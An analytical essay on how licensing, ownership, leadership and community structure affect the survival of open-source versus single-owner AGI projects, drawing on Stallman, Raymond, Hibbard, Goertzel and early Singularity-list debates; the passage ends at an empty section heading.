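# Open-source and single-owner AGI research projects: how ownership, leadership and community structure affect what lasts

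## What it means to own, control and lead a research project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can handle the whole range of intellectual tasks people handle. An AGI could learn chess, draft a contract and plan a laboratory experiment, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Companies, universities and groups of volunteers have tried to build an AGI, and since at least 2000 they have disagreed about whether the code and the results should belong to everyone or to a single person or company.

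The disagreement has practical consequences for volunteers, who may spend years of evenings writing code for an AI project, entering facts or checking other people's entries. They have reason to care who holds the result and what is left if the founder stops. Mindpixel and Open Mind Common Sense, which both collected everyday knowledge from volunteers over the web, lost their leaders in 2006. OpenCog, an AGI project, has combined an open licence with a single dominant leader. A project can be open in some respects and closed in others, so what its volunteers can keep depends on which parts are open.

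### Free software, open source and open weights

The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* defines free software by four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. Changing a program requires access to its source code, the text that programmers write and edit. "Free" refers to liberty, not price, so a company may sell free software. The text editor GNU Emacs is an example of free software.

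Open source covers nearly the same programs as free software, and its licences let anyone use, study, change and redistribute the work. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on both music players and supercomputers, is open source. Open source and free software differ mostly in motive. The GNU Project regards a program without the four freedoms as unjust. In *Homesteading the Noosphere*, the programmer Eric Raymond (1998) described a more pragmatic camp that cared more about having good tools than about opposing commercial software. He noted that the newer label "open source" was meant to avoid the confrontational tone of "free software".

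A maintainer reviews contributions and decides what enters the code, as Linus Torvalds does for the main version of the Linux kernel. A fork is a copy of a project's code that other people develop separately. Andrew Nesbitt mentions an example in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*. The owner of Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, moved it to a licence that is not open source, and outsiders continued developing the older code under the name OpenTofu.

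Training an AI model adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine what the model does. A model has open weights when anyone can download them, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives DeepSeek R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as one example. People often call such models open source, but most of their developers don't release the training data or code.

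The Open Source Initiative maintains the usual definition of open source. Its Open Source AI Definition requires a developer to release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Volunteers tested existing models against the definition, and the Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the results. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, passed. Llama 2, from Meta, and Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, failed. BLOOM, from a large research collaboration, would probably have passed with different licence terms.

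That definition lets a developer hold back training data it cannot legally share, such as patient records, provided it describes the data in detail. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2024) objected that a neural network's training data is its source code, and proposed calling models with undisclosed data "open weights". Stefano Maffulli, the Open Source Initiative's executive director, replied in a comment on the post that developers must release all the data they legally can. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), no single definition has since won general agreement.

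The two sides seem to have different modifications in mind. Someone adapting a finished model to a new job can start from the weights and may never need the original data, but removing part of the data and retraining requires that data or a close substitute. The ability to retrain matters more for a project that has lost its founders, because without it their successors can only adjust the last model the founders left. Full release is possible where the law permits it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT published Boltz-1, a biology model, with its training data.

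### Four things that "open" runs together

When someone calls a project open, they may be referring to the licence on its code and data, who holds its machines and files, who has the right to make decisions, or how influence spreads among its people.

The licence determines what outsiders may do with the work, but not who owns the copyright. According to *Seven Concerns Open Source Should Worry About, Part 3*, contributors to most open-source projects keep the copyright in their own code and license it to everybody, while a minority of projects require them to sign ownership over. In the Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction*, Jonathan Corbet writes that the kernel has thousands of owners, so any attempt to change its licence would almost certainly fail because too many people would have to agree. If one holder owns all the copyrights in a project, it can release the next version under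 different terms, though copies already in circulation keep the old ones.

Possession covers the servers, the domain name, the passwords, the database and any trained model. It matters more for AI projects than the older open-source literature suggests. *Chapter 4. Social and Political Infrastructure*, in the 2005 O'Reilly edition of Karl Fogel's handbook for project leaders, dismisses control of the main server as irrelevant because developers locked out by its owner would simply move their work elsewhere. They can do that when every developer has a copy of the whole project, but not when the volunteers' contributions sit in one database that nobody else has copied. Raymond had drawn this contrast in 1998, writing that custom governs who owns an open-source program, but whoever owns the machines owns whatever part of the online world they host. Nesbitt describes the same problem even in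 ordinary software projects, where willing successors cannot publish a new release because the only account with permission belongs to somebody nobody can reach.

The licence does not give anyone the right to make decisions either. The GNU Project's definition lets anyone distribute a modified version, but it gives no one a right to take part in somebody else's project. Raymond found that open-source programmers nonetheless recognise owners, the people whom the community accepts as entitled to release official new versions. Under rules that appear in no licence, a person becomes an owner by founding the project, receiving it from the previous owner, or adopting it after the owner has disappeared. Anyone adopting a project must first search publicly for the missing owner, make an announcement and wait a decent time for objections.

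A sparkplug leader is someone whose energy starts a volunteer project and keeps it going, whether or not they own any of it. Such a leader can hand over a password in a minute, but has no equally quick way to hand over the trust of a few hundred contributors or their habit of answering the leader's emails.

In the Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* (2023), Thierry Carrez and two colleagues divide openness along similar lines, into open source, open development, open design and open community. Their scheme omits the machines, which is a serious gap for an AI project.

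An invented example shows how separate the four can be. Suppose a programmer called Vera starts Almanac, a website where volunteers type in everyday facts and a program learns from those facts to answer questions.

In one version of the story, Vera puts the code and the facts under an open licence. She also pays for the only server, keeps the trained model to herself and approves every change. Most of the volunteers joined because of her. If she vanishes, the volunteers can legally use whatever they have already downloaded, but they will have no website, no model and nobody they are used to following.

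Possession could instead be shared while the licence stays closed. Three universities each run a full copy of Almanac, including the model, but Vera owns all the copyright and never gave anyone permission to release changes. The site stays up after she dies, but nobody may publish an improved version until her heirs agree.

Or the volunteers might elect a council that rules on every change, while Vera owns the copyright and the server and can usually persuade the council. If she can't, she can still switch the site off. In the last variant, only influence is shared. A dozen enthusiasts recruit newcomers and write the guides, while Vera's company owns everything and makes the final decisions, and hardly anyone has heard of her. Her departure would barely affect morale, but the company could sell Almanac soon afterwards.

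### Communal ownership

Under communal ownership, the contributors own and control the work as a group. For Almanac, this could mean an association that owns the copyright and the server and gives every contributor a vote. In a single-owner project, one person or company holds the rights to the code and results and decides what happens to them.

An open licence alone does not create communal ownership. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, distinguished a pasture that anyone may graze from one that a definite group governs by rules its members can change. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. Downloadable weights resemble the open pasture because anyone may take them, but the developer still decides what to train next and whether to release it. An AI project becomes a commons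 in Ostrom's sense only when a defined community has the right to make these decisions.

In a benevolent dictatorship, one person has the final word, and the others obey by choice because they could copy the code and leave. Fogel compares this leader to a ruler whose subjects could duplicate the whole territory at any moment and move there, in Chapter 4, "Social and Political Infrastructure", of the current edition of his handbook *Producing OSS*. Such a ruler has to compromise. The 2005 edition suggests "community-approved arbitrator" as a better name, since these leaders mostly let discussion run and step in only when it has stalled and most of the group wants a decision. Contributors therefore have real power because they can leave, whereas communal owners can outvote a leader and stay. Thousands of contributors each hold the copyright to a piece of the Linux kernel, but it is still a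 benevolent dictatorship because Torvalds maintains the version that everyone builds on.

Shareholding is only partly like communal ownership. Shareholders own a company together, but their votes are usually in proportion to their shares, and they can sell those shares to people who never contributed anything. GEO's *More Than Ownership* (2022) explains that cooperatives instead give each member one vote. If Vera gave each volunteer a few shares in Almanac and kept 60 per cent for herself, the volunteers would have a claim on any profits, but she could outvote them.

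### What it means for a project to last

Durability also has three parts, because a project's service, product and community can end at different times. The service is what users access, such as a website or a model that answers questions. The product is the code, the data and the trained model. The community is the people who keep working on them.

Good evidence that a service survived its founder would show, with dates, that it still answered requests and, if it depended on volunteers, still accepted contributions. A home page that loads is weak evidence of this.

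The product survives only if other people can obtain a complete version, lawfully change it and rebuild it. Nesbitt describes published packages that run but that nobody can rebuild, because the build process relied on a deleted file or one maintainer's old laptop.

The evidence of a community is that people other than the founder review changes, answer questions and bring in newcomers. Counts of recent activity can mislead, because some projects have a steady stream of updates that all come from an automated program.

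Nesbitt's catalogue also includes mixed cases. In some, developers keep fixing faults but cannot publish the fixes, so the community stays active while users are stuck on an old version. More often, the maintainer has left without telling anyone, and thousands of other programs keep installing the code. About 1.7 per cent of packages on npm, the main registry of JavaScript code, link to a source repository that no longer exists, and people still use some of those packages.

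Fogel distinguishes between a project's operational health, which is its current ability to take in new code and new developers, and its survivability, which is its ability to continue if all the founders left. A project with a tireless founder can be healthy but have poor survivability. One rough measure of this risk is the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of the code with no one who knows it well.

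Linus Nyman and Juho Lindman, writing in the Technology Innovation Management Review's *Open Source Sustainability* (2013), call forking the greatest single tool for guaranteeing that open-source software can go on serving its developers and users. Forking can guarantee only that continuing is possible. The right to fork protects the product, but it does not fund a server or supply people to do the work.

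### Computing power and training data

The right to fork is also less useful in AI than in ordinary software. The GNU Project bases part of its case on the fact that people can copy and change software far more easily than chairs or sandwiches. Processors, like chairs, are hard to copy, and while one group trains a model on a cluster of them, another group cannot use the same machines. Garrido-Merchán calls computing power the part of AI where a commons is hardest to sustain, because its owners can easily meter it and refuse access. A reader signing as Garabaldi raised this difficulty under Schneier's post, asking how useful open source is to people who cannot run the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can execute.

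Training data is an intermediate case. The files are easy to copy, but the labour needed to clean the data, document it and track where it came from is scarce. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) also lists unclear copyright, complicated licences and legal differences between countries among the reasons open-source developers struggle to share data at all.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, people can copy them as freely as code, so the model can remain available after its makers are gone. Developing it further is harder than continuing a forked text editor, because the editor's source code gives people what its authors had to work with. An open-weight release gives them only the last version its makers chose to release, and to train the next one they must find the processors, the money to run them and data they may lawfully use.

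## The case for free and communally owned AI projects

Richard Stallman started the GNU Project after years at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab. He resigned from the lab so that MIT would have no legal excuse to stop him from giving GNU away. In *The GNU Manifesto*, he based the case for free software on the golden rule. He argued that someone who likes a program must share it with others who like it, and so cannot in good conscience sign an agreement not to. David Siegel, who later co-founded the investment firm Two Sigma, had the office next door in the 1980s and argued with him for about two years. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, Siegel (2026) recalls insisting that software would advance only if companies kept control of their code. Stallman eventually persuaded him that code is a body of knowledge, which grows stronger when shared.

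Anyone who doesn't share Stallman's moral views can reject his golden-rule argument, so advocates of open-source AI also make claims about how hard volunteers work, how long their work survives, how many mistakes outsiders catch and who controls very capable machines. A reader can accept any of these claims without accepting the others.

### Motivation: work that nobody can take away

Stallman thought that many programmers would rather work on something they could share with friends than on something an owner could lock up. In steps, the argument is:

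1. Volunteers work for enjoyment, fellowship, recognition or the use of the result.
2. They expect less of these rewards if an owner may later close the project and sell what they made.
3. A suitable licence stops any owner from closing it.

Conclusion: volunteers will give more to a project under such a licence than to one that a single owner can close.

The third premise depends on the kind of licence. A permissive licence, such as the MIT License, lets a company use the code in a closed-source product. A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes a changed version to do so on the same open terms.

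Stallman, in *Copyleft*, gives two examples of how this has worked. The industry consortium MCC normally kept its work proprietary, but it built its C++ compiler on top of GNU's C compiler and so could lawfully release the result only as free software. The computer company NeXT tried to avoid the same condition by proposing to ship its Objective C extension as compiled files, which users would combine with the GNU compiler themselves. GNU's lawyer said the licence did not allow this, and NeXT released the source. Programmers inside companies and universities use the licence in the same way against their own bosses, who can release an improvement only as free software.

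Evidence for the second premise is mixed. Fershtman and Gandal, in *The Determinants of Output Per Contributor in Open Source Projects*, found that projects with more restrictive licences (in practice, copyleft) had many more contributors but much less output from each. The journal version, *Open source software motivation and restrictive licensing*, suggests that because projects publish their contributors' names, people who join for recognition have little reason to do more than it takes to get on the list.

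*The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) found that projects written in C became less active after moving from a restrictive licence to a permissive one, while Python projects became more active. If fear of losing the work to a company were a strong influence everywhere, activity should have fallen in both. The study also found that 83 per cent of the 131 million projects it covered had no licence, so most people who publish code don't seem to give licensing much thought.

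Contributors sometimes leave when an owner closes a project. The company behind Redis, a popular database, moved it to a licence that is not open source. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, found that outside contributors then started a fork called Valkey, and that everyone who made five or more changes to Redis after the move was an employee of the company. Other companies probably paid many of the outsiders for their time, so this is better evidence about contributors in general than about volunteers.

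The strongest evidence against the argument comes from Stallman himself. By his account, the Artificial Intelligence Lab kept some of the best programmers in the world for over a decade on much lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere, but most of them left when offered equally interesting work at a high salary. A company building AGI can make the same offer to a project's best volunteers. Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, combined 41 studies and found that enjoyment, belonging and altruism were no more strongly related to the work people did than reputation, career and pay were. They left out ideology because too few studies had measured it, so their results don't test the motive Stallman cared about most.

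An advocate can reply that the argument compares unpaid work on open and closed projects, and that rich employers can hire people away from both. Omidmand and Nosratabadi also found no sign that being paid stops people from enjoying the work. When critics said that large companies would buy up every small innovator, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in *Transparent AGI* (2016) that some people cannot be bought because they are already rich from other work, though this is true of very few people. The argument about unpaid work gives a founder who depends on volunteers a reason to choose an open licence, but no reason to expect those volunteers to keep up with a well-funded company.

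### Survival: copies that outlast the owner

Johan Pouwelse, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, was thinking about databases when he made the argument from survival. Pouwelse (2000), in *Open Information Pools*, proposed public collections of facts, music, pictures and other material that anyone on the internet could add to and copy in full, as long as the additions stayed public. He warned that when a firm owns a database, the database can disappear if the firm goes out of business, and he thought public information ran a smaller risk. His reasoning applies to any project:

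1. Every owner may go bankrupt, lose interest, die or have a change of heart.
2. If only the owner has a complete copy, or the right to use one, nobody else can carry on.
3. If other people have complete copies and may lawfully change them, they can carry on without the owner.

Conclusion: work that anyone may copy has a better chance of outliving its founder than work that only its owner may copy.

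The public can lose a database even if its owner survives. Pouwelse mentioned a film database with about 200,000 entries and an audio CD database with about 500,000. Both had been open and then closed, so users could no longer copy the whole contents. The CD database was still receiving more than 600 contributions a day. The closures fit his warning about owners, but the continued contributions count against the argument from motivation, because the contributors either didn't know about the closure or didn't much mind it.

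Pouwelse also wanted several sites to hold the full database and exchange updates, with no single person or organisation in control. He suggested broadcasting each update through an internet newsgroup. Under one of his schemes for checking contributions, whoever first entered a record would approve later changes to it, but a contributor who didn't answer within a reasonable time would lose that right to the person proposing the change.

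Sceptics can dispute the third premise, because a copy doesn't come with people able and willing to work on it. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source licences to other terms since 2018. She found only five lasting forks, all from licence changes at three companies. For two of the three forks she studied closely, the original project's owner had employed almost everyone who worked on it, so newcomers had to take over the code. One of those forks belonged to a single company, Amazon.

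Stallman had already conceded part of this. The users of a free program can hire any available programmer to maintain it, he wrote, but there may be no competent programmer available, and no licence can change that. The conclusion still holds because it is only that these users have a better chance of keeping their program maintained than the users of an abandoned proprietary one, who can have the money and a willing programmer but no legal right to continue the work. How much this advantage matters in practice has to be judged from what happened to AI projects such as Mindpixel after their leaders were gone.

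For AI models, the argument applies only to what a developer has already released. Siegel points out that the companies publishing open weights don't promise to release the weights of their most capable future systems.

### Scrutiny: many readers and testers

Probably the best-known argument for open source is that if enough people test and develop a program, somebody will soon identify almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone. Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often* condenses this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and names it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds. Torvalds objected to an earlier wording that did not separate finding a problem from understanding it. In his experience, one person usually finds the problem and another understands it, and finding it is harder.

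1. Each reader or tester has different habits and knowledge, and so notices different faults.
2. Open work can attract more readers and testers than any closed group can hire.
3. They can all search at once without getting in one another's way.

Conclusion: people will find more of the faults in an open AI than in a comparable closed one.

The third premise explains why a large crowd can help find bugs, even though it would slow down most programming. If 100 programmers all have to coordinate with each other, 4,950 pairs of people need to keep in touch. People hunting for bugs only need to report to whoever coordinates the project, so 100 of them need 100 lines of communication.

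Raymond's evidence was the Linux kernel. He argued that so many people had changed such a complex system that it should have collapsed under hidden faults if the law were false. But Linux is one success, and Raymond himself credited Torvalds with an unusual instinct for avoiding bugs. His contrast with GNU Emacs is more informative. Both programs were free software, so outsiders had the right to read their code. But the developers of Emacs's core worked on it between infrequent releases, while Torvalds in the early 1990s sometimes released a new kernel more than once a day. Outsiders were more useful to Linux because they were reading the current version and Torvalds acted on their reports.

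Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, applied the idea to machines more intelligent than people. When he wrote *Open Source AI* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence hoped for a design that would provably stay friendly to humans however much it changed itself. The researcher Shane Legg had argued that nobody can prove what an AI will achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he only wanted to prove that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sided with Legg because an AI has to implement its intentions in the physical world, so a guarantee about its intentions also needs a guarantee about the world. He thought the next best thing to a proof was to have as many intelligent people as possible look for flaws in the design. He argued that an open design would be useful even with a proof, because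 proofs often contain mistakes and somebody would have to check that the design met the proof's conditions.

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) added that closed software projects rarely get as much criticism as public ones, and that theorists outside a closed project cannot find specific flaws in its design.

All of them were writing about designs that a person can read. Much of what matters in a present-day AI model is in its weights, and reading those doesn't show what the model will do. A contributor to Debian's *Explain why freedom matters here* gives the example of a model that decides what happens to each comment on a website, but isn't source code and is hard or impossible to analyse directly. Siegel describes an open-weight release as a vast pile of numbers that people can run but cannot explain. He doesn't think the model can explain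 itself either, because the reasons it gives are a plausible story made up afterwards and may not match the computation that produced the answer.

One reply is that Raymond was counting testers as well as readers. Anyone with the weights can give a model strange inputs, look for patterns in its mistakes and publish the results, and thousands of people can do this at once. Torvalds's distinction limits this reply, because open weights let a crowd find faults, but fixing some of them requires expensive retraining that most of the crowd can't afford.

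Another reply is to ask for more than weights. Siegel wants developers to publish the code that built a model and the data it learned from. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, takes a similar position. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the foundation's list of what users need to control machine learning, which includes the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model and the source code. With all of these, outsiders could look for errors in the data and the training procedure, but they would still have to run the model to find out how it behaves. The many-readers argument is therefore strong for ordinary code, but for a large neural network it mostly supports having many testers.

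The Thousand Brains Project hopes to avoid the problem by building a different kind of AI. It is a nonprofit that grew out of the company Numenta, and its system, Monty, is based on a theory of how the human neocortex works. Writing for the project in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Viviane Clay says that people can easily see how Monty reaches its conclusions, and that the project releases its training data along with its code so outsiders can reproduce the results. She also says Monty is nowhere near replacing anyone's job. Nobody yet knows whether a much more capable version would be as easy to follow.

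### Power: who may direct a very capable AI

Hibbard's main concern in 2008 was that a small group would use AI to rule everyone else. He expected superhuman machines before the end of the century. Because they would do every job better than people, he thought that under existing law they would leave everyone unemployed and make their owners very rich. The rich would also buy artificial extensions to their brains. Other people could then no longer understand the language of the most intelligent humans and machines, which would shut them out of politics. Hibbard wanted the danger of rule by a small group to get as much attention as the conflict between machines and humanity that most warnings about AI described.

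Hibbard compared AI developers to agents, people who make decisions on behalf of others, as legislators do for voters and executives do for shareholders. Agents can serve their own interests instead, and the usual protection is to let the people they represent see what they are doing. In his view, the designers of a superhuman AI, and the officials and executives who control its resources, would represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not". The law did not recognise this, so they might feel no obligation to anyone, and even conscientious ones would face intense temptation. He wanted law and public opinion to treat them as humanity's agents and to require transparency from them, including an open-source design.

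The argument for shared control extends this reasoning:

1. Whoever directs a very capable AI makes decisions on behalf of everyone it affects.
2. Nobody should have that power unless the people affected can see how they use it and can stop them.
3. A single person or a closed group can hide its decisions and ignore objections.

Conclusion: no single person or closed group should direct a very capable AI.

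Publishing the design meets only half of the second premise, because people who can see a decision may still be unable to stop it. Hibbard relied on democratic politics for the other half. He hoped that a broad public movement would form and that governments would act on its wishes, advised by scientific bodies such as the US National Academies.

This is why Hibbard found the Singularity Institute puzzling. By his account, its long-time leader had expressed contempt for public opinion and politics, yet also held that only strict constraints on AI design could prevent disaster. Hibbard asked who would enforce those constraints if not governments. He wondered whether the institute meant to build a friendly AI that would take control of the world before governments could react or better-funded competitors could finish. He also couldn't see why an organisation with so little regard for public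 opinion worked so hard on publicity. He acknowledged that its leadership was becoming more diffuse and that Goertzel, its director of research since 2007, was leading it to sponsor an open-source project, OpenCog. But Goertzel and Pitt wrote in 2012 that the institute had come to prefer closed approaches to AGI.

Hibbard knew that open code might help malicious or incompetent people build harmful AIs. He expected competent and well-meaning developers to stay ahead of them, and democratic governments to win the race because they controlled more technology than any other institution. He rejected the comparison with nuclear and biological weapons, whose secrets humanity has arguably been right to keep. He argued that the elites who hold those secrets have good reason not to use the weapons, because doing so would destroy productive capacity and their own legitimacy. An elite that used AI selfishly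 would lose nothing and gain power, and it could use the AI to stop anyone else from building one.

His comparison with weapons has held up better than his forecast about governments, which has not come true so far. Siegel describes the most advanced models of 2026 as completely closed, with a handful of companies deciding what the models can do.

Hibbard's only evidence for the good effects of openness came from his own software. In 1989 he released Vis5D, which he called the first open-source system for three-dimensional visualisation, and he later released VisAD and Cave5D in the same way. None of his fears about this came true, and he was repeatedly surprised by the generosity of users and developers. The mailing lists had some foolishness but never a flame war, whereas users of a proprietary system in his own department had constant problems with mistrust and technical faults. He admitted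 that this evidence was anecdotal. It is also weak evidence about how people would behave with control of a superhuman AI at stake, because scientists sharing a visualisation tool have little to fight over.

Hibbard returned to the subject in 2016, when he, Goertzel and three others launched a petition for transparent AI. In *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues wanted AI to be something humanity does for itself rather than something a small group imposes on everyone else. They expected people in poorer countries to adapt open systems to local needs without waiting for a company to find a profit there. Critics answered that an open design would also be available to a "Dr. Evil" and would be safer with a "Dr. Good". In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) asked how anyone would know that Dr. Good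 really was good. He cited Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret.

Goertzel and Pitt were more tentative. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, even saintly ones, but said they had no rigorous argument for open development. They thought nobody could calculate whether its benefits outweighed the risk of a malicious fork. But they disputed the idea that secrecy is reliable protection, because somebody can subvert a closed group's leaders, outsiders can seize its work by force, and a member can defect and take the work elsewhere.

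Most of their paper consists of nine recommendations for making an AGI more likely to treat people well. Five of these concern how to build and raise it:

- give it the capacity to learn ethics from rules, examples, habits and empathy;
- teach it in stages, as people teach children;
- give it a stable hierarchy of goals;
- keep people closely involved while it begins to improve itself;
- build a community of AGIs that can correct any member that goes wrong.

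They also recommended working out the ethics of AGI alongside the software, and starting soon, because better computers and tools would later speed up development and leave less time to think. Finally, they recommended connecting the system to the internet so that a wide range of people could teach it, and holding long discussions between people who disagree deeply to agree on the values it should follow.

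A closed company could do most of this. But the discussions about values would be hard to reconcile with control by one owner, because Goertzel and Pitt wanted every side to agree that the final set of goals captured enough of what mattered to it. That would give people outside the project a say in what the AGI is for, which no software licence does.

Clay makes a more recent version of this case for the Thousand Brains Project. She thinks it unrealistic to expect one well-meaning organisation to keep control of a powerful technology, so the project lets everyone study it and prepare defences. She also sees no reason to think that having fewer people in control makes misuse less likely. The Thousand Brains Project's *Our Licence and Patent Pledge Explained* gives wide adoption as the reason for choosing the MIT License. This licence lets companies build products on Monty without sharing their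 code, so the project has given up the protection that Stallman valued most in exchange for more users. Numenta still holds the patents, which Clay regards as a defence against lawsuits, but it has promised not to enforce them against anyone who doesn't use patents against Numenta, its affiliates or its licensees.

One forum member, ash, replied that open releases of earlier AI systems had mostly helped people who already had the most resources. Robotics would be worse, ash argued, because anyone can rent an expensive server by the hour but hardly anyone can get a production line. Clay agreed that many future uses would need hardware that not everyone can get, but answered that somebody will build this technology anyway and that building it together in the open is the safest way. This is a reason to prefer open development to secret development, but factory owners would still have their advantage.

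### What a licence can secure, and what takes a vote

A project's survival requires the least. An open licence is enough as long as other people keep complete copies, even if the founder never gives anyone else a vote.

A licence alone is also enough for the motivation argument if the licence is copyleft and contributors keep their copyrights, because no single owner can then change the terms of later versions.

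For ordinary code, an open licence is also enough for scrutiny, because critics can put corrections the leader rejects into a fork. But if fixing a fault in a large model requires retraining it, critics need either a great deal of computing power or some say over how the owner of that computing power uses it.

Only the argument from power requires shared decision rights. Contributors can tolerate a benevolent dictator because they can copy the code and leave. But if somebody else's AI takes people's jobs or selects their news, they cannot escape those effects by copying the code. The P2P Foundation's *P2P AGI* accepts that one organisation will probably lead the work on AGI, but insists on substantial democratic input.

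Shared control might not require an open licence. Commenting on Hibbard's *Getting the word out about the petition*, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna supported transparency about how AI works and what people use it for, but thought open-sourcing advanced systems was dangerous. An elected body could in principle inspect a system and direct its use while nobody else had the right to copy it. In *AI On the Internet Should Be Transparent* (2023), Hibbard rejected a similar proposal for auditors who would keep the details secret, because companies have often captured their regulators and he would not trust any small group with that role.

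## The case for keeping code and results under one controller

On 1 January 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan to reach the Singularity, the arrival of intelligence greater than any human's, by using open-source AI development to start a new industry. His target date was 2010. He later added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* saying that the Singularity Institute, founded in July 2000, did not then intend to use an open-source method.

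Somebody who signed as Reason asked on a mailing list why the institute had no project on SourceForge, a website that hosted open-source software. Ten or twenty part-time programmers might help there, Reason suggested. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that July, in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, that the institute might open-source some of its tools, but not the AI itself. Reading Eric Raymond had persuaded him that open source suits certain kinds of project and that general AI isn't one of them. He made three objections, and Reason (2001) disputed all of them the same day.

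### Whether volunteers can help with an early design

Yudkowsky thought open source works best when people already understand what they are making. Linux was modeled on Unix, an older operating system, so its programmers knew what the finished product should do, whereas nobody had ever made a general intelligence. Reason replied that a project needs only a mostly complete design at the highest level, which its leaders can divide into smaller parts until each is ready to code. Reason added that any software project without such a design is in trouble, whether it is open or closed.

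Yudkowsky also doubted that an AI project could attract volunteers. They usually want running code that already does something impressive, and an AI might need an enormous amount of programming before it did anything. Reason thought a half-finished tool would be enough to attract them, especially if it had the glamour of AI, as would a demonstration or a framework (a skeleton program with gaps for others to fill).

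Finally, Yudkowsky argued that open source suits scattered, loosely coordinated contributors, whereas an AI would probably need a very tightly knit team, especially at the start. Reason agreed about the start. But in every project Reason had seen, at least 80 per cent of the programming time went on completing work that had already been specified and prototyped. The institute could therefore have a small team write the framework, then publish it and see who volunteered to build the components.

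Yudkowsky (2001) replied that coding a mind would be more complicated than that. If some part did prove separable, the institute could give it to a part-time volunteer inside a closed-source project. The rest would require "continuous creativity and deep understanding from everyone on the team", and he expected the problem to grow as they worked on it.

The two disagreed mainly about whether an AI divides into parts that people can build without understanding the whole. If Yudkowsky was right, a crowd of volunteers would have been little use in 2001. But a small team can publish all its code and still turn away outside contributions, so his objections concern who should do the work more than who should be allowed to read or copy it. One objection, that a new project starts with nothing to show, is also weaker now because anyone can download an open-weight model that does impressive things.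 Goertzel also favored closed code in 2002, for his own reasons.

### One architect or fifty specialists

The argument about team size came up again in September 2005 on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in the Singularity. Michael Wilson, who had tried to design an AGI with other people, had written elsewhere that this "just doesn't work for nontrivial designs", at least while the field was so young. He argued that AGI was hard to understand, harder to explain, and didn't split into modules that people could work on separately. He would not have been surprised if the first AGI came from one "mad genius" architect, perhaps with a team that followed instructions and built the less important systems.

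Justin Corwin brought Wilson's message to SL4 to disagree with it. In *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*, Corwin (2005) wrote that he could not think of one person who had produced both the innovative theory and the complex final design of any important part of the modern world. Google's founders, two graduate students with a simple idea, did not design its computer clusters, its file system or MapReduce, the software that spread its calculations over many machines. These systems affected what the company could do in ways the founders had not planned. Corwin also thought a lone designer was too likely to get stuck, run out of ideas or drift towards more interesting problems.

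Stephen Reed changed his mind on the same question while working at Cycorp, a company of about 50 people that was building Cyc, a large collection of common-sense facts and rules in formal logic. In *Re: Development models*, Reed (2005) recalled that before 1999 he had hoped one motivated person could assemble an AGI from published research and open-source components. Six years at Cycorp convinced him that it would take a large, integrated team. The company employed philosophers to write the facts and rules, linguists to work on grammar and vocabulary, and programmers who specialised in automated reasoning. He thought a sole inventor could get stuck in any one of these specialisms.

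None of this evidence is strong. Wilson's failed collaborations don't show that he would have succeeded alone, and Cycorp needed philosophers partly because it had chosen to write down common sense by hand. No one had built an AGI by either method. But Reed's account does show that sole ownership and a small team are separate choices, since Cycorp was one company with one management and still needed about 50 people.

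The essay *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* later questioned Yudkowsky's belief that a small institute might beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had said that AI was not the kind of problem people solve by adding people or computers. He put more weight on choosing bright researchers and leaving them free to work. The essay argued that people habitually give individuals too much credit. Einstein published the theory behind the atomic bomb in 1905, but the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, involved more than 100,000 people. One commenter predicted that the easiest route to AGI would be to use a great many people and a great deal of computing power. The leading AI companies' approach is now much closer to that than to Wilson's single architect.

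A small team is also at a particular disadvantage when both it and its rivals work in secret. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a simple model in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, in which an AI needs several key ideas, researchers find them at random, and every group must find all of them itself. If one researcher has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a given idea in some period, ten researchers together have about a 63 per cent chance. For an AI that needs three such ideas, the group's chance of finding them all is about 25 per cent and the lone researcher's is under 0.1 per cent. The group is nearly 300 times as likely to succeed, though only ten times as large. If everyone shares their ideas instead, the winner only has to add the last one, and a group's chance is roughly proportional to its size. Small teams therefore benefit from openness in general, even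 if each would prefer to keep its own work private.

### Giving everyone a copy

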